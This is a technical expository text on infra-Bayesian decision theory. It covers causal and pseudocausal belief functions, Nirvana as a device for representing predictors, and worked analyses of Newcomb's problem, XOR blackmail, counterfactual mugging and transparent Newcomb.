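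Some maps from policies to probabilities don't correspond to any environment. In one example, the agent's only possible first action is to switch on a machine, and a light then turns green or red. The agent then presses a left or a right button. The map gives green a probability of 3/4 if the policy presses left after green, and 1/4 if it presses right after green. The policies "always left" and "always right" take the same action before the light comes on, but the map gives green a different probability under each. No environment can do this, because the probability of green would have to depend on an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

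A map can also fail when nothing depends on the future. Suppose the light is green with probability 1/2 under every policy, but after a red light the machine pays $1 exactly if the policy would have pressed left after a green one. The policies "always right" and "left after green, right after red" both take the actions in the history "red, right, $1", but this history has probability 0 under the first policy and 1/2 under the second. So "agree so far" refers to the actions along one history, and the policies may differ elsewhere. Counterfactual mugging has this structure, since the payment in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other.

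### The causality condition

With sets, we might try the same test and require policies that agree along a history to give it the same *range* of probabilities. This isn't enough. Suppose a fair coin sets the light, and after the agent presses a button the machine pays $1 or nothing. Write g(left) for the chance of getting the dollar after a green light and a left press, r(left) for the chance after a red light and a left press, and so on. The agent's belief links these chances in a different way for each policy:

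| Policy | Distributions in its set |
| --- | --- |
| Left after both colours | g(left) = r(left), with any value from 0 to 1 |
| Left after green, right after red | g(left) = r(right), with any value from 0 to 1 |
| Right after green, left after red | g(right) = r(left), with any value from 0 to 1 |
| Right after both colours | g(right) = 1 − r(right), with any value from 0 to 1 |

Each of the four sets is closed and convex, and the ranges match. For example, the history "green, left, $1" has a probability between 0 and 1/2 under both policies that press left after green. But an environment has to fix all four chances at once. The first three rows make them all equal, and the last row then makes them all 1/2. Only one environment fits the whole table, and it gives every policy an expected payoff of 50 cents. In the table, only "always right" is guaranteed that expected payoff. The other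 three policies are guaranteed nothing, because under each of them the agent might lose after both colours, so no set of environments produces this belief.

We therefore need a condition that tracks each distribution across all the policies. Kosoy and Appel state it using *partial policies*, which give the agent's actions up to some point and leave the rest open. "Switch on the machine and press left after green" is a partial policy that gives no action after red. Its possible outcomes are the histories at which its instructions run out: "red", "green, left, $1" and "green, left, nothing". The *empty policy* gives no instructions, so its only outcome is the history in which nothing has happened yet.

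If we extend a partial policy, each of its outcomes either stays the same or splits into longer histories. We can *project* a distribution over the longer histories back onto the shorter ones by adding up the probabilities of all the longer histories that begin with the same shorter one. For example, the probability of "red" is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that begin with a red light.

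An *outcome function* assigns one distribution to each partial policy. When one policy extends another, the distribution for the longer policy must project onto the distribution for the shorter one. This restates the earlier condition for a single environment. If two policies both take the actions in a history h, they both extend the partial policy that takes only those actions, so they must give h the same probability. An outcome function therefore determines an environment, except for how it responds to histories that never happen.

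The *causality condition* requires that, for every partial policy π and every member of Θ(π), some outcome function assigns that member to π and assigns every other partial policy a member of its own set. In other words, every distribution the agent considers possible under one policy must belong to a complete environment that the agent could also face under all the others.

The machine in the table violates this condition. The set for "always left" contains the distribution in which the agent always gets the dollar, with g(left) = r(left) = 1. Extending it to the two mixed policies forces both r(right) and g(right) to be 1, but in every distribution in the set for "always right", if one of them is 1, the other is 0.

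### Recovering the environments

To cover beliefs that aren't crisp, Kosoy and Appel use *a-environments*, which are to environments what a-measures are to distributions. An a-environment is an environment e with a weight λ ≥ 0 and a constant payoff b ≥ 0. When it interacts with a policy π, it produces the a-measure with the same λ and b and the distribution that π and e produce. They interpret λ as how much the agent cares about the environment or, if λ is below 1, as the probability that the environment exists. In the latter case, b is the part of the expected payoff that comes from the possibility that it doesn't exist. An ordinary environment has λ = 1 and b = 0.

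Projection doesn't change the weight λ or the constant b. An outcome function made of a-measures therefore has the same λ and b for every policy, and corresponds to a single a-environment.

Proposition 1, from the third post of Kosoy and Appel's 2020 sequence, gives conditions under which a set of environments can be recovered from a belief function over policies. Suppose the belief function Θ satisfies the causality condition and every Θ(π) is nonempty, closed and convex. Let S be the set of all a-environments that produce a member of Θ(π) for every partial policy π. Then S is also nonempty, closed and convex, and it produces exactly Θ as its belief function over policies.

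The proof has four steps:

- *S is nonempty.* Take any member of any Θ(π). The causality condition extends it to an outcome function, and the ratios q(hao)/q(h) turn this into an a-environment. The ratios can't conflict, because the distributions in an outcome function all agree once we project them onto a shared beginning.
- *S is closed.* If a sequence of a-environments in S converges, so do the a-measures they produce with each policy. Each Θ(π) is closed and contains the limit, so the limiting a-environment is in S.
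- *S is convex.* A mixture of two a-environments produces, with any policy, the same mixture of their a-measures. Each Θ(π) is convex and contains this mixture.
- *S produces Θ.* By definition, S never produces anything outside Θ(π). In the other direction, the causality condition extends any member of Θ(π) to an outcome function, and the a-environment we get from it is in S and produces that member.

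Mixing environments means choosing one by lottery at the start, not averaging their responses at every step. For example, if one environment always shows o0 and another always shows o1, an even mixture of them shows either o0 forever or o1 forever, each with probability 1/2.

### Two environments and the mixtures between them

Gelb works through a small example of a crisp causal law. The agent takes action a0 or a1 and then observes o0 or o1. After a0, the probability of o0 is 1/12 in environment μ₁ and 1 in environment μ₂. Under a policy that starts with a0, the four possible histories a0o0, a0o1, a1o0 and a1o1 have probabilities (1/12, 11/12, 0, 0) in μ₁ and (1, 0, 0, 0) in μ₂.

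The last two entries are also 0 for every mixture, because the agent doesn't take a1. That leaves the probability of o0, which is 1/12 + 11t/12 for a mixture that puts weight t on μ₂. If we draw the possible probabilities of o0 as a line from 0 to 1, the policy's set is the segment from 1/12 to 1.

To compare this policy with one that takes a1, we also need to know how the environments respond to a1. Suppose that after a1, μ₁ gives o0 a probability of 1/2 and μ₂ gives it 1/4, and that the agent receives $12 for observing o0.

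| Weight on μ₂ | Probability of o0 after a0 | Probability of o0 after a1 | Expected reward for a0 | Expected reward for a1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 | $1 | $6 |
| 1/2 | 13/24 | 3/8 | $6.50 | $4.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | $12 | $3 |

The lower expectation is $1 for a0 and $3 for a1, so the agent takes a1. The worst environment for a0 is μ₁ and the worst for a1 is μ₂.

We can plot each environment as a point, with the probability of o0 after a0 on the horizontal axis and the probability of o0 after a1 on the vertical axis. The mixtures of μ₁ and μ₂ form a diagonal of the rectangle that runs from 1/12 to 1 horizontally and from 1/4 to 1/2 vertically. For each action, every environment in the rectangle gives o0 a probability that some mixture also gives it, so the whole rectangle has the same belief function over policies as its diagonal. The rectangle contains an environment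 that gives o0 a probability of only 1/12 after a0 and 1/4 after a1. No mixture of μ₁ and μ₂ is this bad for both actions, but adding this environment to the set doesn't lower the value of either action.

### Environments that change nothing

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the same redundancy with an even simpler case. The agent acts once and considers two environments possible, "always o0" and "always o1". Now add a third, which copies the agent's action:

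| Environment | Observation after a0 | Observation after a1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always o0 | o0 | o0 |
| Always o1 | o1 | o1 |
| Copy | o0 | o1 |

The copying environment does what "always o0" does if the agent takes a0, and what "always o1" does if the agent takes a1. Kosoy and Appel call it a "chameleon environment" because adding it doesn't change the set of distributions for any policy.

The set recovered using Proposition 1 is the largest possible. If we start with a set of environments, compute its belief function over policies, and then recover a set from that function, we get every original environment plus all the chameleons.

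An environment is redundant only if, under *every* policy, it behaves like something already in the set. This condition is harder to meet when the agent acts more than once. Suppose the set contains "always o0" and "always o1", and a third environment copies each action in turn. An agent that takes a0 and then a1 will observe o0 and then o1, which neither of the first two environments nor any mixture of them can produce. But an environment that copies only the first action and then repeats the same observation forever is still redundant.

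This makes it hard to say that a maximin agent believes in one particular set of environments. An agent whose set contains only "always o0" and "always o1" seems to believe that the action has no effect on the observation, while an agent that adds the copying environment seems to allow that the action might determine it. Their views about cause and effect are very different, but no reward function could lead the two agents to value a policy differently.

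A Bayesian agent could tell the difference. If it gives each of the first two environments a probability of 1/2, it expects o0 half the time whatever it does. Moving any probability to the copying environment makes o0 more likely after a0 than after a1. The maximin agent loses this connection between action and observation because it finds the worst case separately for each policy.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that the belief function over policies is more fundamental than the set of environments. This seems right for agents that judge each policy only by its own set of distributions, as the maximin and Hurwicz rules do, but it isn't right for rules that compare two policies within the same environment. Suppose the agent gets $1 for observing o0 and has to pay a cent to take a0. With only the first two environments, a1 is better by a cent in both, so maximality eliminates a0. If we add the copying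 environment, where a0 is better by 99 cents, maximality permits a0. So for an agent that uses maximality, whether its action can affect the observation is part of its belief.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to the difference. Kosoy has pointed out that this rule reduces to the maximin rule if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function, and we can do this reduction with a-environments. We drop the one-cent cost and give each environment a constant payoff equal to $1 minus the best expected reward available in it. The constant is 0 for "always o0", $1 for "always o1" and 0 for the copying environment. Both actions have a value of $1 until we add the copying environment, which lowers the value of a1 to 0 and leaves a0 at $1. The copying environment is no longer a chameleon, because after a1 it has the same observation as "always o1" but a smaller constant.

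The redundancy also depends on policies being deterministic. Suppose the agent gets $1 if its action and the observation have the same number, and the environment is either "always o0" or "always o1". Each action fails in one of these environments, so both actions have a worst-case value of 0. An agent that chose its action by tossing a private fair coin would win half the time in either environment. Now add an environment that shows o1 after a0 and o0 after a1. It is a chameleon for deterministic policies, but the agent with the coin always loses in it. If we treat the coin as part of the environment, as Kosoy and Appel do, tossing it becomes a third action with its own set of distributions, which shows whether the observation can depend on how the coin lands.

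It seems more accurate to say that a causal hypothesis describes what could happen under each policy, and that a set of environments is one way to explain it, than to say that the agent believes in the largest set. Choosing the largest set would restore uniqueness, but it would also attribute to someone who started with "always o0" and "always o1" the belief that their action might control the observation, which they may have meant to rule out.

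### The remaining conditions

Kosoy and Appel require several other properties before they call a belief function over policies a hypothesis. Some of them concern *Nirvana*, an imaginary observation of infinite reward that they use to represent predictors. In plain words, the conditions are:

- Every policy has at least one possible a-measure that gives Nirvana no probability. Otherwise the agent would pursue an infinite reward that it will never receive.
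- Each policy's set is closed and convex, and it includes everything we could add without lowering the value of any payoff.
- A single upper limit on weights and constants works for all policies, ignoring a-measures that never affect a minimum.
- If every history pays 0, the worst policy has a value of 0. If every history pays 1, the best policy has a value of 1.
- The sets for partial policies that stop after finitely many steps and the sets for complete policies determine each other.
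- Removing everything that involves Nirvana leaves sets that still fit together.
- A change that affects only the distant future of a policy changes its set only slightly.

The fourth condition sets one scale for all policies, because rescaling each policy's set separately could change which policy is best. A crisp belief is already on this scale.

The fifth condition lets us specify a hypothesis by its sets for complete policies alone. A distribution over infinite histories belongs to a policy's set if all its finite beginnings belong to the sets for the corresponding partial policies, since no finite amount of evidence could rule it out. Every distribution in a partial policy's set must come from a complete policy that extends it, or from mixtures and limits of such distributions.

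Most of these properties don't need checking in advance. Suppose we start with an arbitrary collection of a-measures for each complete policy, without Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel prove that we only have to check that no collection is empty, that the limit on weights and constants exists, that late changes have small effects, and that the values can be rescaled. We can then obtain the other properties by adding mixtures, limits and harmless extra members, which changes the values of all policies only by one rescaling and one constant shift.

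The causality condition is an additional requirement, and adding harmless members is not always enough to meet it. The machine with the four linked payouts satisfies every requirement for being a hypothesis, even though no set of environments produces it.

Kosoy and Appel later found this 2020 formalism clumsy and embarrassing, with too many technical conditions and workarounds. They rebuilt it in *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (2021), which defines beliefs only on complete policies. It also works mainly with the values a belief gives to payoffs rather than sets of a-measures, which shortens many proofs from pages to a few lines.

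The newer version also describes causal hypotheses more simply. A *deterministic environment* gives exactly one observation for each history and action. With one round, two actions and two observations, there are four: "always o0", "always o1", the copying environment and its reverse. Any environment with random responses is equivalent to a probability distribution over deterministic ones. A causal hypothesis is a belief about which deterministic environment the agent is in, and in the crisp case this belief is a credal set.

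Choosing a policy is therefore a bet on a fixed table of responses, much like a bet on the colour of a ball. The agent doesn't know the table's entries, but its choice of policy can't change them. No such table exists for the machine whose light depends on which button the agent would press later.

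## Writing a predictor as a set of environments

A predictor responds to the agent's policy, like the machine whose light depended on a later button press. An environment can't do this, but Kosoy and Appel found a way to represent many predictors with sets of environments. The set has one environment for each policy the predictor might be responding to, and an imaginary reward stops the environments that assume the wrong policy from being the worst case.

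### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The agent knows that a predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if it expected the agent to two-box.

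*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one holds. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing.

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the theory recommends one-boxing. It recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

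A single ordinary environment can reproduce these payoffs. The agent sees what is in the opaque box only after choosing, so the environment can show a full box after one-boxing and an empty one after two-boxing. This gets the order of events wrong but produces the same histories. Predictors are harder to represent this way when what the agent observes *before* acting depends on its policy, as in the blackmail and mugging problems below. The construction is still easiest to see in Newcomb's problem.

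### Writing policies into environments

We start with a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history, the latest action and the agent's policy. An environment can depend only on the history and the latest action, so we fix the rule's policy input to some policy π′. In the resulting environment, the predictor responds to π′, whatever policy the agent really follows. We do this for every possible policy and collect the resulting environments in a set.

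Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor gives two environments, each with a policy written into it. The opaque box is full if that policy is "one-box" and empty if it is "two-box". These environments alone don't represent the predictor, because they still allow it to be wrong. A one-boxer gets nothing if the written policy is "two-box", while a two-boxer always gets at least $1,000, so a maximin agent would two-box.

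Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the written policy, the next observation is *Nirvana*, which counts as infinite reward and ends the history.

| Agent's policy | "One-box" written | "Two-box" written | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The maximin agent now one-boxes. It doesn't expect to reach Nirvana, because the worst case for each policy is the environment where the written policy is correct.

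The same method works for an unreliable predictor, because Nirvana follows only when the agent departs from the policy written into the environment, not when the predictor makes a mistake. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the box is full with probability 0.9 in the environment with "one-box" written into it, and with probability 0.1 in the environment with "two-box" written into it. The worst-case expected payoff is then $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

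### Why the written policy matches the real one

An agent that follows a policy π never reaches Nirvana in the environment with π written into it, so the worst case for π is finite.

Suppose an environment has a different policy π′ written into it. If there is any chance that the agent will act against π′, its expected reward there is infinite, so neither that environment nor a mixture that gives it any weight can be the worst case. The environment could be the worst case only if π differs from π′ solely in histories that have probability 0. Newcomb's problem has no such environments, because the agent always gets to choose.

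This argument only works if policies are deterministic. If the agent could toss a private coin to decide between one-boxing and two-boxing, it would have a 50% chance of contradicting the written policy in each environment. Its expected reward would then be infinite in both, so it would prefer the coin to one-boxing. The problem disappears if the coin counts as part of the environment, because a written policy can then include the toss.

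### Pseudocausality

The histories with probability 0 matter because an undetected mismatch could give the agent a worst case that doesn't belong to its real policy. *Pseudocausality* rules this out. A belief function over policies Θ that doesn't involve Nirvana is pseudocausal if the following holds for all policies π and π′:

If a member of Θ(π) gives positive probability only to histories in which every action is the one π′ would take, it also belongs to Θ(π′).

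The members are a-measures, so their weights and constant payoffs must also match. Kosoy and Appel also impose the condition on partial policies. The condition means that a false prediction must either have some chance of being shown false or lead to something that could have happened anyway.

Any set of ordinary environments meets this condition, because an environment can't distinguish two policies that never visibly differ.

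But a belief can be pseudocausal without coming from such a set. The machine with the light is an example, because its light has a positive probability of turning green and of turning red under every policy. If two policies press different buttons after at least one colour, they therefore have a positive probability of acting differently. No distribution for one policy is then compatible with the other, so the condition holds automatically. The same is true of the machine with the four linked payouts. With Nirvana, a set of environments can represent either machine.

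The condition fails for some perfect predictors, such as one that fills a *transparent* box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box full. If it wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to disprove the prediction.

Brittany Gelb uses the same name for a weaker condition on problems with one distribution per policy. It requires an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories are all compatible with π* is also optimal. The condition allows an undetected mismatch as long as it can't make the best policy look worse than it is.

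### Adding and removing Nirvana

Theorem 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's 2020 sequence relates pseudocausal hypotheses to causal ones, which Proposition 1 can turn into sets of environments. It has two parts:

- If we add Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis, we get a causal hypothesis. Removing Nirvana again gives back exactly the hypothesis we started with.
- If we remove Nirvana from any causal hypothesis, we get a pseudocausal one.

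The theorem covers partial policies that stop after finitely many steps, which are enough to determine a hypothesis.

To add Nirvana, we take each a-measure in the set for a shorter partial policy and extend it to a longer partial policy by assuming that any further action leads straight to Nirvana. We then add mixtures and limits of the resulting a-measures. To remove Nirvana, we discard every a-measure that gives it a positive probability.

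In Newcomb's problem, the only possibility under the empty policy is that nothing has happened yet. Extending this to "one-box" gives a history in which the agent one-boxes and reaches Nirvana. The set for "one-box" now contains $1 million with certainty, Nirvana with certainty, and the mixtures of the two. The set for "two-box" is the same, but with $1,000 in place of $1 million.

These sets satisfy the causality condition. For example, the certain $1 million belongs to the environment with "one-box" written into it, which pays $1 million after one-boxing and leads to Nirvana after two-boxing. If we discard everything with a chance of Nirvana, only the certain $1 million and the certain $1,000 remain.

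The theorem needs pseudocausality to prevent the sets from gaining members. Suppose some member of Θ(π) is compatible with π′ but isn't in Θ(π′). An environment that produces this member with π also produces it with π′, because the two policies act the same on every history to which the member gives positive probability. The member gives Nirvana no probability, so it remains when Nirvana is removed, and the set for π′ ends up with a member it didn't have before.

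If we start with a causal hypothesis, removing Nirvana and adding it back may give a different set of environments. This doesn't change any policy's worst-case value, because a-measures with a chance of Nirvana never determine a minimum.

### Missing probability instead of infinite reward

Kosoy and Appel also considered a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward forever. They thought it was more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Part five of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Gelb published in 2025, lets probabilities sum to less than one, which has a similar effect without a special observation.

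A *contribution* on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. If the total is 1, θ is a probability distribution. If the total is less than 1, we can interpret the difference as the probability of a logical contradiction.

A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero function and every contribution made by lowering the values of one of its members.

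Gelb uses losses instead of rewards. Each outcome x has a loss L(x) from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The expected loss of a supracontribution is the maximum of Σ θ(x)L(x) over its members θ, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes this maximum.

We can imagine an adversary who picks the most damaging member of the set. Each written policy is one of the adversary's options. When the agent contradicts that policy, that branch of the history stops and its probability disappears. The adversary can cause loss only through the remaining probability, so a contradiction reduces its influence over the result.

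To convert losses into rewards, let the reward be 1 − L(x). One minus the expected loss under θ is then

Σ θ(x)(1 − L(x)) + (1 − Σ θ(x)).

The first part is the reward from the remaining outcomes, and the second is the missing probability. A contribution is therefore an a-measure whose weight and constant payoff add up to 1. Missing probability has the same effect as the highest possible reward, so it is Nirvana with a finite payoff. The extra contributions in a supracontribution never matter to the agent, because lowering θ can't increase the loss.

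### XOR blackmail

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can perfectly predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. This problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

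Evidential decision theory recommends paying because, among owners who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites and lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1 million. But a policy of paying changes only who receives a letter, not who has termites. Owners who would pay get one 99% of the time and lose $10,990 on average, while owners who would refuse get one 1% of the time and lose $10,000 on average.

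*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has an earlier version of the blackmail problem with larger sums. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the agent's actions asks it for $100 million. Evidential reasoning again recommends paying. If the researcher follows the same rule as the blackmailer, a policy of paying costs the agent $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

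Causal decision theory recommends refusing the blackmail, but its reasoning contradicts the story's premise that the predictor is infallible. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a causal reasoner named Carl has termites and has received the letter. Asked what would have happened if he had paid, he answers that he would still have had both and would also have lost the money. In that case the predictor would have been wrong. Fiona, who treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor can also work out, answers that if she had paid, she wouldn't have received the letter.

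Gelb's model removes the impossible case that Carl describes. It measures loss in millions of dollars, so paying the blackmailer has a loss of 0.001 and termites have a loss of 1. The possible combinations are:

| Agent's policy | Written policy | Outcomes that remain | Missing probability | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Pay | Letter and payment (0.99), termites without a letter (0.01) | 0 | 0.01099 |
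| Pay | Refuse | No letter and no termites (0.99) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | Termites without a letter (0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | No letter and no termites (0.99), letter and termites (0.01) | 0 | 0.01 |

The largest expected loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. As rewards, these are 0.98901 and 0.99, so the agent refuses.

In the third row, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, but the agent contradicts the written policy, so that branch disappears. The only remaining harm is from termites without a letter, so this environment is exactly as bad as the correct one, and the tie doesn't affect the value of refusing.

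### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, because the agent knows that the coin landed tails and would get nothing for the $100. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) recommends paying, because the agent should follow the policy that was best before it observed anything. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing.

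Gelb again sets the loss to 0 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst. Gaining $10,000 therefore has a loss of 0, and losing $100 has a loss of 1. Breaking even has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, because it is only $100 better than the worst outcome.

| Agent's policy | Written policy | Outcomes that remain | Missing probability | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Pay | $10,000 on heads (0.5), −$100 on tails (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
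| Pay | Refuse | Nothing on heads (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 on heads (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing on heads or tails (1) | 0 | 0.990 |

The worst case is 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing, which are rewards of 0.5 and about 0.01. The agent pays.

The agent still pays if it updates after seeing tails, because its a-measures include constant payoffs. We can check this in dollars, using infinite Nirvana. The environment with "pay" written into it keeps a weight of 1/2 on tails and gains a constant of $5,000 for the prize on heads. The other environment has the same weight but a constant of 0. Paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 in the first environment and leads to Nirvana in the second. Refusing leads to Nirvana in the first and is worth nothing in the second. The worst case is therefore $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, the same as before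 the toss.

The second row of the table is nearly the worst case for paying, because missing probability counts only as the best ordinary outcome. This finite penalty can be too small when the agent is unlikely to be asked. Suppose Omega asks for the $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. A policy of paying is really worth $9,899. But if the written policy is "refuse", only 0.01 of the probability goes missing when the agent pays, and the expected loss is still about 0.98. An agent using Gelb's model for a single round would therefore prefer a certain $500, which has a loss of about 0.94. With infinite Nirvana, it would play and pay. Repeating the game gives the agent more chances to expose a false prediction.

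### Is Nirvana an arbitrary device?

In a later note on the 2020 introduction, a coauthor admitted that Nirvana, the promise of an infinite reward that never arrives, had looked like a "weird hack that happens to work", but added that it comes straight out of the mathematics in its most elegant form. This is because Nirvana can be derived from an agent conditioning on its own policy.

Theorem 3.1 answers this more directly by showing that we can remove Nirvana. This leaves a belief function over policies that specifies what happens if the agent one-boxes and what happens if it two-boxes. Under the maximin rule, the agent makes the same choices as it did with Nirvana. We need Nirvana only to describe the belief as a set of environments.

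*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* skips Nirvana in this way. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the program's belief depends directly on its policy. The program took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and took both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. The program had the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this shows that an agent can use such a belief without Nirvana, but not that it can learn one.

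Removing Nirvana also has practical advantages. A set that includes it works only with the maximin rule. Under the Hurwicz rule, for example, one-boxing and two-boxing would both have an infinite upper expectation, so any positive weight on it would make their scores equal. Nirvana also complicates updating, because an a-measure that gives it some probability in an excluded branch would gain an infinite constant. Kosoy and Appel have to discard these a-measures before updating, and they recommend removing Nirvana before combining several hypotheses into a prior.

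The objection therefore doesn't weaken the theory much, but the reply limits what Nirvana can explain. The belief function over policies already contains the assumption that the predictor responds to the agent's real policy. Nirvana lets us express this assumption with environments, but doesn't justify it.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that is certain the predictor is right compares $1 million with $1,000, just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The infinite reward might seem to be only a roundabout way of giving probability 0 to false predictions. But the two theories disagree about the other problems:

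| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The evidential agent first updates on what it has seen and then asks what its action would be evidence for. In XOR blackmail, once it has received the letter, it treats paying as evidence that the house has no termites. Once it has seen the coin land tails, it treats the $10,000 as irrelevant. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, including their outcomes in branches it has since ruled out. In XOR blackmail, it therefore counts every case where a house without termites gets a letter because the agent's policy is to pay.

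This reply works against ordinary evidential decision theory, but not against a version that chooses a policy before observing anything. An agent using that version would refuse the blackmailer, because its expected payoff is −$10,000 given a policy of refusing and −$10,990 given a policy of paying. It would pay Omega in the mugging, because its expected payoff is $4,950 given a policy of paying and $0 given a policy of refusing.

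The difference in these problems comes from choosing policies in advance, the central idea of UDT, and not from using sets or Nirvana. Somebody who thinks an agent should ignore the heads branch once the coin has landed tails will not be persuaded by the infra-Bayesian calculation, since it includes that branch from the start. Sets become important when the agent also has Knightian uncertainty. If it can't assign a probability to termites, the evidential agent has no expected payoffs to compare. The infra-Bayesian agent can still refuse, because refusing costs less on average than paying for any fixed probability of termites below 1, and the same if termites are certain.

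## Why some perfect predictors fit no ordinary set of environments

Nirvana keeps a false prediction from being the agent's worst case only if the agent has some chance of proving the prediction false, and some perfect predictors never give it that chance. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing.

### Transparent Newcomb's problem

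In Kosoy and Appel's version, one box always holds $1. The other box is transparent, and a perfect predictor puts $100 in it only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent looks at the transparent box and then takes either that box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). It can plan differently for a full box and an empty one, so it has four policies:

| Policy | What the agent sees | What it gets |
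| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | Full box | $100 |
| One-box only if full | Full box | $100 |
| One-box only if empty | Empty box | $0 |
| Always two-box | Empty box | $1 |

Updateless decision theory recommends either of the first two policies. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because an agent who sees a full box can get $101 by taking both. The predictor foresees this, so a causal agent finds the box empty and leaves with $1. Evidential decision theory has trouble if the predictor is perfect, because the agent then never takes both boxes after seeing a full one, and the theory can't condition on an event of probability 0.

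Writing each policy into an environment, as in the original problem, gives the following payoffs:

| Agent's policy | "Always one-box" written | "One-box only if full" written | "One-box only if empty" written | "Always two-box" written | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | $100 | $100 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| One-box only if full | $100 | $100 | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |
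| One-box only if empty | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The policy "one-box only if full" should be worth $100, but its worst case is $1. This happens in the environment with "always two-box" written into it, where the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as both policies require. The policies differ only in what to do with a full box, and since the agent never sees one, the agent can't show that the prediction was wrong. "One-box only if full" therefore ties with "always two-box", and a maximin agent has no reason to prefer it. "Always one-box" is just as good in the real problem, but its worst case is even lower.

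### Checking pseudocausality

Pseudocausality requires that a distribution in one policy's set also belongs to the set of any other policy that would take the same actions in all of its histories. In this problem, each policy leads to one certain outcome, so there are only three outcomes to check:

| Certain outcome | Policies that would take these actions | Policies whose sets contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
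| Full box, one-box, $100 | Always one-box; one-box only if full | Both |
| Empty box, one-box, $0 | Always one-box; one-box only if empty | One-box only if empty |
| Empty box, two-box, $1 | One-box only if full; always two-box | Always two-box |

The first line meets the condition, and the other two violate it. Adding the missing outcomes would restore pseudocausality, but these are the same outcomes that spoiled the two good policies.

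No other set of environments gives the right belief either, with or without Nirvana. To represent an agent that always two-boxes, the set needs an environment that shows the agent an empty box and then pays it $1. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full also two-boxes when it sees an empty box, so it would get $1 in that environment too, even though a perfect predictor would have filled the box for it.

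An environment that misdescribes the problem can still lead the agent to the best policy. Suppose the environment always shows a full box and makes the $100 vanish when the agent reaches for both. One-boxing on a full box then pays $100 and two-boxing pays $1. A similar environment worked in the original problem, where the agent saw the contents only after choosing. Here it gives the agent false expectations about what it will see. An agent that always two-boxes would expect a full box, and would lose any side bet it made on seeing one.

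### Predictors that sometimes make mistakes

Suppose that the predictor does the opposite of what it should with probability ε, and that an agent receives a finite reward R for refuting it. Two environments matter for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full.

If the written policy is the agent's own, the box is full with probability 1 − ε, and the agent gets $100. With probability ε the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1. Its expected payoff is therefore 100(1 − ε) + ε dollars.

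If the written policy is "always two-box", the box is empty with probability 1 − ε and the agent gets $1. With probability ε the predictor fills the box by mistake. The agent then one-boxes, refutes the prediction and gets R. Its expected payoff is (1 − ε) + εR.

The environment with the true policy is the worst case only if the second value is higher than the first, which means that

R > 1 + 99(1 − ε)/ε.

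| Error rate ε | True expected payoff | R must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $90.10 | $892 |
| 0.01 | $99.01 | $9,802 |
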